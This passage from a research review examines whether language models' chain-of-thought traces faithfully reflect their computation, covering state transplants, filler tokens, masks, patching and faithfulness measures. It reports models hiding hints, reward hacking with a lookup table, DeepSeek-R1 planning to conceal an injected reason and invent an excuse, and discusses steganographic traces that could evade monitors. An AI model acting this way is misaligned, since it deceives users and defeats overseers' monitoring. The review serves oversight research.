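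The choice also matters in practice. Suppose a developer removes a hint before the model answers. The rate of the hinted answer falls to 0.55 if the system sends the trace back to the model as text, but only to 0.70 if it keeps the cache for the trace.

### Evidence that states carry more than the words

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment to a cached-state transplant. Four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each read a one-sentence document and answered a factual question, such as what the capital of France is. The researchers then asked each model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge.

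Before asking the model for the source of its answer, the researchers replaced the states stored for the question and answer with states from another run, which had the same question and answer, word for word, but a different document. The reported source switched to match the other run in 100% of eligible cases on all four models. When they replaced the document's states instead, the reported source never changed, although the models could still quote the new document.

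In this task, the model's report depended entirely on the stored states, not on the document available when it made the report. This result may not extend to hints, for two reasons. The outcome was a report about earlier processing, where stored states seem especially likely to matter. The transplant also included the states of the question, which is part of the prompt.

*MEMENTO* (2026) measured the effect on problem-solving. It trained models to reason in blocks, summarise each block, and continue without access to the block. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3-8B answered correctly 66.1% of the time when the software kept the summaries' original states. When the software recomputed the states from the same summaries without the blocks, accuracy fell to 50.8%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model had trained with the original kind of states and was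 unfamiliar with the recomputed ones.

A second test in the same work avoids that problem. The researchers hid a random five-digit code in a block and trained a small network to read it from the model's internal states in the summary that followed. The network got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance, although the summary's words had nothing to do with the code. This shows that the states contained information about the code, but not that the model used it.

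Filler tokens separate a model's words from its internal states more cleanly. The model receives a row of dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. This filler is the same for every question, so its words can't carry information about a particular problem. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. In one middle layer, adding filler reduced the answer position's attention to the question from 15.8% to 3–4%, and the filler received 13–18%.

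They then tested whether the states at the filler positions affected the answer. They used 500 pairs of problems such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The two problems in each pair had the same number to add but used different facts. When they copied the states of 100 dots from the first problem to the second, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried information specific to the problem, though usually not enough to make the model switch to the first problem's answer.

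Higher accuracy alone would be weaker evidence. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that filler raised accuracy in many of them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. But in one test of Qwen3-235B without worked examples, filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when a mask stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so they could not have been processing the question.

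A real trace can match the model's computation much more closely than a row of dots does. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, Brauer and colleagues could read each intermediate value in the model's states just before the model wrote it down. However, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that copying states from single trace tokens into a run without reasoning could lead to the correct answer, even when the written trace was wrong.

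### Cutting a route or feeding it another prompt

The eight-arm experiment measures the direct route by changing which prompt the answer attends to. Many studies instead block the answer from attending to the prompt. They set the attention scores A_ij to minus infinity for every answer position i and prompt position j, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero and increases the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

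This attention mask corresponds to none of the eight arms, because the model attends to neither the plain prompt nor the hinted one. Its effect includes the loss of the question, the options and the instructions as well as the hint. In the earlier example of a trace that concludes "Paris", the model could no longer attend to the options to find which letter to give.

Masking only the hint's tokens doesn't recover the missing arm either, because the states of any later prompt tokens still reflect the hint. Masks can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the information they hide. Some positions are attention sinks, which Brauer and colleagues describe as absorbing surplus attention instead of carrying content. Masking them sends that attention elsewhere, and the model may then behave differently than in any ordinary run.

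Separable effects require feeding, because they compare two prompts the model could receive at the answer stage. Cutting instead tests how a system would behave if its answers could never draw on the prompt directly.

Wang and colleagues built such a system. They first fine-tuned models on examples in which the answer had to follow the trace despite a missing or misleading question. When the model then wrote an answer, they masked the question but left the multiple-choice options visible. Their overall faithfulness score is the geometric mean of four measures, two of which appear below. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

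| | Answers that changed when dots replaced the trace | Answers that changed with a new question and the old trace | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 4.2% | 35.8% | 0.165 |
| **Training only** | 7.8% | 23.0% | 0.217 |
| **Mask only** | 61.0% | 1.8% | 0.627 |
| **Training and mask** | 63.6% | 0.2% | 0.646 |
| **Training, question deleted** | 37.4% | 20.2% | 0.374 |

The mask produced most of the improvement, and accuracy did not fall (92.2% originally, 94.4% with training and the mask). But part of the gain in the first column follows from the mask's design. With the question hidden and the trace replaced by dots, the model can only guess from the options, and random guesses among four options would change 75% of the answers. The masked system does depend on its trace, but this doesn't show that the original model depended on its trace to the same degree.

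The 0.2% is more informative. The mask hides the new question only from the answer, so the new question can still alter the trace states. On these science questions, such alterations almost never changed the answer.

The result was very different for true-or-false questions from StrategyQA. When Wang and colleagues swapped in a new question but kept the old trace, the share of answers that changed rose from 22.6% with none of the question hidden to 65.0% with all of it hidden, although the mask was supposed to remove the question's direct influence. They explain that hiding the question also hides the statement the model has to judge. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because two true-or-false guesses made with the same probabilities would differ at most half the time. The new question may have affected the answer through the trace states, or the model may often have produced something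 other than "true" or "false". They chose to hide 80% of the question, which gave the best accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also compared the mask with deleting the question before the model answers. Deletion removes the question from both the direct route and the trace states, because the model recomputes those states from the remaining text. The overall score was lower with deletion than with the mask, at 0.374 against 0.646 on ARC-Easy and 0.444 against 0.650 on the harder ARC-Challenge. They attribute the difference to the states that the mask preserves.

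Two of the deletion figures are hard to reconcile with this account. If the question is gone, changing it shouldn't affect the answer, yet 20.2% of answers changed. Chance is an unlikely cause, since only 0.2% of the masked system's answers changed under the same sampling settings. And when dots replaced the trace, 62.6% of answers stayed the same, although the model should have had little information beyond the options. Until someone explains these figures, the comparison can't show how much the state route contributes.

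### Patching the trace layer by layer

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, intervened on the trace's positions instead of the prompt's. They ran each model on a question with reasoning and on the same question without it. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the internal states at the reasoning's positions with states from the run without reasoning. They measured how far this lowered the log-probability of the reference answer, and compared the drop with the average drop from patching random positions outside the reasoning:

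CMI = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

This "CoT Mediation Index" runs from 0 to 1. They set it to 0 when the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and use 0.001 as the smallest allowed denominator.

The index, averaged over layers and 20 StrategyQA questions, was low for all eleven models. It was highest for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct (0.123) and Phi-4-mini-reasoning (0.082). It was only 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning matters more than size, and that some models bypass the reasoning they are given.

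The experiment is weak evidence about traces, mainly because the models didn't write the reasoning. For StrategyQA, they were given facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." In a second test, on questions about common misconceptions, they were given only that sentence. They had no reasoning to use, so an index near zero there is unsurprising. A third test included worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the index ranged from 0 to 0.868, but the model was DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot.

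The index also doesn't reflect the size of the effect. A reasoning drop of 0.002 with no control drop gives an index of 1, even though the answer's probability falls by only 0.2%. Some of the control patches also change nothing, because both prompts begin with the same question and a token's states depend only on the text up to that point. The states at the question's positions are therefore identical in both runs, which makes the control drop smaller than it would be if every patch altered something.

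Like a mask, the patch gives the model an input it would never normally receive. Because the prompt without reasoning is much shorter, many of the reasoning's positions have no real counterpart in it. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that patching can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the mechanism they are studying.

They also warn that a low index at one layer doesn't prove a bypass. The model may have moved the information from the reasoning to other positions in an earlier layer, and then later patches would come too late to affect it. The published results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, including the number of layers, which suggests a copying error.

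### Masks as measures of faithfulness

Jia and colleagues used masks to measure faithfulness and compared the results with measures based on gradients. Two of their measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the model's normal distribution of answers and its distribution under a mask:

direct-effect measure = D(p(y | x, c) ‖ p(y | c))

necessity measure = D(p(y | x, c) ‖ p(y | x))

The direct-effect measure blocks the answer from attending to the prompt, and the necessity measure blocks it from attending to the trace. A faithful model should score low on the first measure and high on the second. The gradient versions leave attention intact and calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token, then compare the prompt's share of this sensitivity with the trace's.

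The direct-effect and gradient measures differ in whether they count the prompt's influence on the trace states. The direct-effect measure excludes this influence because the mask leaves it in place, although the notation p(y | c) suggests otherwise. The gradient measure includes it because a small change in a prompt token also changes the trace states. A model whose prompt acts mainly through the trace states could therefore look faithful on one measure and unfaithful on the other.

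To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as did a measure of how well another model could predict the answer from the trace. The necessity measure ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

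Jia and colleagues conclude that the necessity measure is unreliable, but it may have correctly measured something else. The judges checked whether the trace disclosed the hint, whereas necessity measures whether the answer depends on the trace. A model that discloses the hint in a trace its answer doesn't need would score low on necessity. The test also does little to confirm the measures that succeeded, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

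The direct-effect measure has a separate weakness when models are very confident. If the normal run gives one answer a probability near 1, the divergence is roughly −log q, where q is that answer's probability under the mask. It is 0.7 if the mask lowers the probability to 0.5, and 4.6 if it lowers it to 0.01. A mask that merely confuses the model can therefore produce a large "direct effect". Jia and colleagues found that, on a model trained to repair code, this measure rose and fell irregularly with the model's confidence, while the gradient version varied more smoothly.

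### Training the answer to use the trace

Jia and colleagues also tried to change which routes a model uses. In reinforcement learning, a model generates solutions, receives a reward for successful ones, and has its parameters updated to make those more likely. They changed only the update, in four ways:

- **Update mask:** block the answer's attention to the prompt while computing the update.
- **Gradient mask:** leave attention intact, but keep the update from strengthening that connection.
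- **CoT Gradient:** let only the trace's positions contribute directly to the update.
- **FACT:** disturb the prompt's internal states and train the model to succeed anyway.

When the trained model runs normally, all three routes are open again, so any improvement must come from what the model has learned rather than from a mask that forces it to use the trace.

In the first experiment, a small model learned arithmetic with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow wrong hints more often, but its traces rarely contained the hinted number. All four changes made the number appear much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong. The number's appearance doesn't always show that the model disclosed its use of the hint, because when the hint is correct, a trace that works out the right answer will contain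 the number anyway.

To test the causal routes, the researchers changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the trace, for example by doubling it, and compared how far each change moved the answer. This is much closer to feeding a route than cutting it, because the model always sees a complete prompt. With ordinary training, the prompt's influence increasingly dominated the trace's. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace's influence was about as strong as the prompt's or stronger. However, the researchers could only edit the hinted number in traces that contained it, so this result depends partly on how often the number appeared.

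In the second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and received a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and none of the four changes stopped the cheating. After ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed the lookup table, and the gradient mask did no better. With the other three changes, the traces revealed it much more often.

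The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints afterwards. It compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary training, because the two masks needed too much computation at this scale. Both models followed the wrong hints about equally often and solved problems without hints equally well. But as ordinary training went on, the traces for answers that followed a hint became less likely to reveal it. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of such traces contained at least an implicit sign of the hint.

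## What an effect through the trace leaves unsaid

Measuring every route shows how much of a hint's effect passed through the trace, but not whether the trace gives an accurate account of the hint. A hint can slant the trace without being mentioned in it, and the answer can depend on that slanted trace. Researchers disagree about whether such a trace is unfaithful.

### Incomplete or misleading?

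Zaman and Srivastava tested small models under the usual rule, which counts a trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. By this rule, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful, whatever the model, question set or hint. They argue that the rule confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across many components at once, while a trace is a single sequence of words, so any trace has to compress the computation and leave parts out. A hint may go unmentioned for this reason, and the indirect effects they measured show that such a hint can still influence the answer through the trace.

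Zaman and Srivastava also applied other tests to the traces that had failed the hint rule. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares hint. These results are weaker evidence against the hint rule than they seem, because the two tests measure different things. The ellipsis test measures whether the answer depends on the trace, and the hint rule measures whether the trace discloses the hint, so a trace can pass one and fail the other without either test being wrong. Zaman and Srivastava also call the hint rule a useful measure of reporting.

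Their argument does rule out the common inference that if a hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the trace, it must have bypassed the trace. Jia and colleagues use such a hint to illustrate a shortcut from prompt to answer, but the hint may have acted by biasing the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava's more direct evidence for incompleteness comes from repeated sampling. They kept the samples that ended in the hinted answer and estimated the chance that at least one of k such traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, the chance was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it and below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata or black-squares hint, the chance hardly rose as k grew. They conclude that the professor hint's influence was already present and that more samples revealed it, since random mentions would have become more likely at a similar rate for every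 hint.

But random mentions can produce both patterns. If a model mentioned a hint in a random 13.4% of runs, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs would be 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or about 0.90. If it mentioned another hint in 0.5% of runs, the chance would be 0.08. The curves show that models mention professors more often than metadata, but not what happened in the runs that mentioned neither. The fifteen other traces a model might have written also don't help someone who reads only one.

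For critics, that reader is the one who matters. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. They would mislead a rejected applicant whether gender had influenced the choice through the written reasoning or by another route.

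The two sides mostly agree on what happened in such cases but disagree about what a reader may conclude. If the answer depends strongly on the trace, a reader can expect a different argument to produce a different answer, but can't assume that removing a prompt feature the trace never mentions would leave the answer unchanged. "Incomplete" is fair for a trace that omits one of many small influences, but too mild for the nursing explanations, which omit the factor that decided most of the choices.

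The evaluation group METR takes a middle position in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asks whether a trace contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, not whether it contains everything that influenced the decision. This standard is reasonable for a monitor looking for a particular kind of misconduct, but it has to be set separately for each use.

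### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the causal standard itself in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed at length. Its target is the pure chain, in which the prompt affects the answer only through the trace:

```
prompt ──► trace ──► answer
```

An accurate trace doesn't need this structure. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer while processing the prompt, and the same computation may then produce both the trace and the answer:

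```
trace ◄── computation ──► answer
```

Here the trace correctly describes how the model got its answer, although the model would have given the same answer without it.

The pure chain doesn't guarantee an accurate trace either. The text might appear to argue for A because of B while its wording hides, by steganography, an argument for A because of C. The answer would depend entirely on the trace, but a reader would learn the wrong reason for it. A slanted trace also gives the reader the wrong reason, even though it contains no hidden code.

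The post also gives a reason to doubt that the pure chain is desirable. In its example, a machine takes control of a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. "French" is the honest ending, but an experimenter who corrupts traces would count it as unfaithful. The objection is weaker against transplants, where the model wrote both traces itself.

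The example may also explain a puzzling early result. Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models' answers depended less on their traces. Nostalgebraist attributes this to larger models finding more questions easy. Lanham's group had evidence for this explanation, since how often a trace changed the answer at all was a good predictor of the results of their other tests.

These arguments show that faithfulness shouldn't be defined as the answer's dependence on the trace, but they leave a practical problem. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, editing the trace can't show whether it is an accurate record or an invented one, because the answer stays the same either way. The evidence has to come from changing the prompt or looking inside the model.

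### Injecting a reason into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested in the same conversations whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning and whether the model discloses that influence. They asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared. They then inserted a passage into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, and let the model continue from there.

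Each passage had an "extreme" version, which gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a "plausible" version, which gave a milder reason, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name. Each model received each request 100 times with each version and 100 times with no passage, for a total of 45,000 runs.

After the model wrote each list with a passage, Hao and colleagues asked it why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. A language model judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

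| | Item listed, no passage | Item listed, extreme passage | Item listed, plausible passage | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The extreme passages lowered the item's rate by 73 to 92 percentage points. Hao and colleagues give that range for both the extreme and the plausible passages, but the plausible ones lowered DeepSeek-R1's rate by only 56 points.

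The models usually made up a reason instead of disclosing the real one, for example that Einstein's main work came too early in the century or that the list was meant to cover a variety of fields. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the injected hatred in its reasoning about the follow-up question, added that the user must never know, and planned an academic-sounding excuse.

The experiment leaves little doubt that the lists depended on the traces, but it doesn't show that they depended on the *reasons* in them. Each passage contained an instruction as well as a reason. The model that supposedly excluded Einstein for being human listed Curie, Bohr, Fermi, Feynman and Turing in the same conversation. It followed the instruction but ignored what the reason implied. Injecting the instruction alone would show whether the reason made any difference. If it made none, a model that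 attributed the exclusion to its hatred of humans would pass the disclosure test despite giving an inaccurate account of its behaviour.

The disclosure rates also cover every run with a passage, including runs that kept the item on the list and so had no omission to explain. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures of plausible reasons came from runs that omitted the item, its rate among those runs would be 63%, not 35%. Under the same assumption, its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding about extreme reasons holds.

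The setting may have encouraged concealment. In the published conversations, a system prompt told the model that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without the model's permission. The position of the text also mattered. When Hao and colleagues put an extreme passage about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 said it had left Lincoln out because the user told it to, but when they put the same passage in the model's reasoning, it invented a historical justification for the omission.

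Hao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's internal activations during these explanations with directions associated with character traits. The match was strongest for sycophancy, at a correlation of up to 0.56. This is weak evidence of a mechanism for concealment, because the researchers didn't compare the invented explanations with honest ones, and any polite reply might match the sycophancy direction.

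This failure also differs from a slanted trace, because the injected reason appeared in plain words in the trace and only the later explanation hid it. Anyone monitoring the trace would have seen it. The result is therefore a warning against asking a model for its reasons instead of reading its reasoning.

### Paraphrases and changes of meaning

An answer may depend on only part of a passage, so finding that a change to the text changes the answer doesn't show that the text's meaning is responsible. A content-sensitive test checks this with a paraphrase, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and an edit that changes the meaning but as little of the wording as possible. If the meaning is responsible, the answer should stay the same after the paraphrase and change after the edit.

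| | Answer changes after the edit | Answer survives the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer survives the paraphrase** | The answer follows the meaning | The model ignores the trace, or corrects the edit |
| **Answer changes after the paraphrase** | The answer is sensitive to any change | The answer follows the wording, perhaps a hidden code |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that the answer should change *predictably*. In a trace where a shop sold 12 apples at $2 each, changing the 12 to 15 should change the answer from $24 to $30, not just to any other number. When a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer, as in the structured tasks described earlier, we can predict the new answer for every edit.

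Ye and colleagues generated paraphrases as controls for the steps they corrupted, which lets them subtract the effect of rewording alone. But they didn't filter the paraphrases for quality as they did the corrupted steps, reasoning that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. That needs checking, because a paraphrase that drops a number or a "not" changes the meaning.

The test addresses the worry about steganography, because a paraphrase should destroy a code that depends on particular words. It doesn't detect an undisclosed hint, because a trace slanted toward the hinted answer passes both parts of the test without mentioning the hint. A paraphrase keeps the slant, so the model should still give the hinted answer, and an edit that reverses the argument should change the answer.

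### Do the cited concepts move the answer?

To detect omissions, an experimenter has to change the prompt and compare the factors that affect the answer with those cited in the trace. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes one test that changes the prompt. The experimenter writes a new prompt that alters the factors presented as decisive in the trace, then checks whether the model behaves as the trace implied. This test can expose a false claim about a factor mentioned in the trace, but it can't reveal a factor the trace omits.

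Matton and colleagues cover both cases by starting from the question. A language model lists the concepts in it, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. For a question x and a concept k, they define

causal effect = average over v of D(P(Y | x with k set to v) ‖ P(Y | x))

where v runs over the alternative values and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also measure how often the model's explanations imply that k influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between these two quantities across its concepts. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

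One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. "Undetermined" is one of the options.

| | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What each man was doing** | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| **The event they signed up for** | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| **Their wealth** | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
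| **Faithfulness score** | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and said the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the details about the men's wealth, which left the question at least as ambiguous, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The wealth details had apparently triggered a trained tendency to avoid stereotyped answers, which the models didn't mention in their explanations.

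Summarising faithfulness as a correlation can also hide an important omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 although it almost never cited wealth, which had a large effect on its answer, because a single well-reported concept outweighed the omission. Matton and colleagues argue that the pattern of omissions can matter more than the score. They note that GPT-3.5 had the highest overall score on these questions (0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o) but hid social bias more often. With only 30 questions, the 90% intervals for the three models overlap widely.

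On medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, a patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but the model's explanations never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

These are total effects, because changing the question can change both the reasoning and the answer. They don't show whether gender or wealth acted through the trace. A transplant could show that, but the explanation leaves out the same concept either way.

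A more recent study looks for the concepts inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. Their test has three steps:

1. Have the model answer without a trace, and record the features active where it gives the answer.
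2. Have it write a trace and answer again, and record the features active at the same point.
3. Remove the features common to both runs from the run without a trace, and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

The experiments covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of features that were active only without the trace, even when the two removals were matched in size. But the similarity between the two runs hardly predicted the size of this drop. Examples with above-median similarity had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. So finding the same concepts in both runs is poor evidence of how much the answer relies on them.

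This is a test of nostalgebraist's second diagram, in which one computation lies behind both the trace and the answer. It partly supports that picture, because the direct answer relies on concepts that are also active after a trace. The test is weaker evidence about faithfulness than the paper's title suggests. Concepts active at the end of a trace may not be ones the trace cites. The study compared concepts with the trace's actual words only in a few case studies, where some influential concepts never appeared in the text. It also kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace, which excludes every case where reasoning changed the answer.

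### The argument that reasoning is latent

If the text can omit important concepts, it may be the wrong thing to study. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens in a model's internal states and that the trace shows only part of it. The rival hypotheses are that the words themselves carry the reasoning, and that extra computation in any form would help just as much.

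The strongest argument for this position is an experiment comparing the effects of words and internal states. Wang identified states that seemed to carry intermediate conclusions, then either corrupted the words and preserved these states, or preserved the words and removed the states. Corrupting the words did less damage than removing the states, by 4.9 points on school mathematics problems and 5.6 points on generated reasoning tasks. It did more damage, by 1.9 points, on questions where the model had to follow a visible plan for looking up documents. Wang accepts such exceptions but would abandon the default if experiments with matched computation repeatedly found that changing the words had the stronger effect.

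The comparison is limited because a model processes its own words through internal states, and states preserved from before the corruption may still contain the meaning of the original words. If they do, the experiment can show where the information was when the model answered, but not whether the model could have obtained it without writing anything.

The best reply is that some reasoning can't stay internal, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A model has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upwards through them. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on it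 for Google's Gemma 3 models and provide a program that does the same for other networks.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation, and every step needs the result of the one before. A calculation of 1,000 steps then needs at least 17 passes through the layers, with at least one written token between consecutive passes. Filler dots don't help, because they add positions that run in parallel, not layers that run in sequence. Nostalgebraist's post makes the same point informally, describing the trace as a bottleneck that all the additional sequential computation has to pass through.

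This narrows Wang's claim without refuting it. A model can solve short problems within its layers, possibly including the school mathematics in Wang's experiment. The limit on unwritten reasoning also depends on the architecture, since a model that fed its internal states back to its early layers could reason for much longer without writing tokens. Even when a calculation has to pass through the words, it may not rely on their ordinary meaning, so the paraphrase test is still necessary.

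The limit on sequential computation also doesn't help with hints. A model needs very little sequential computation to detect that a professor prefers option B and to favor that option, so it can do both entirely within its layers and write only the resulting argument.
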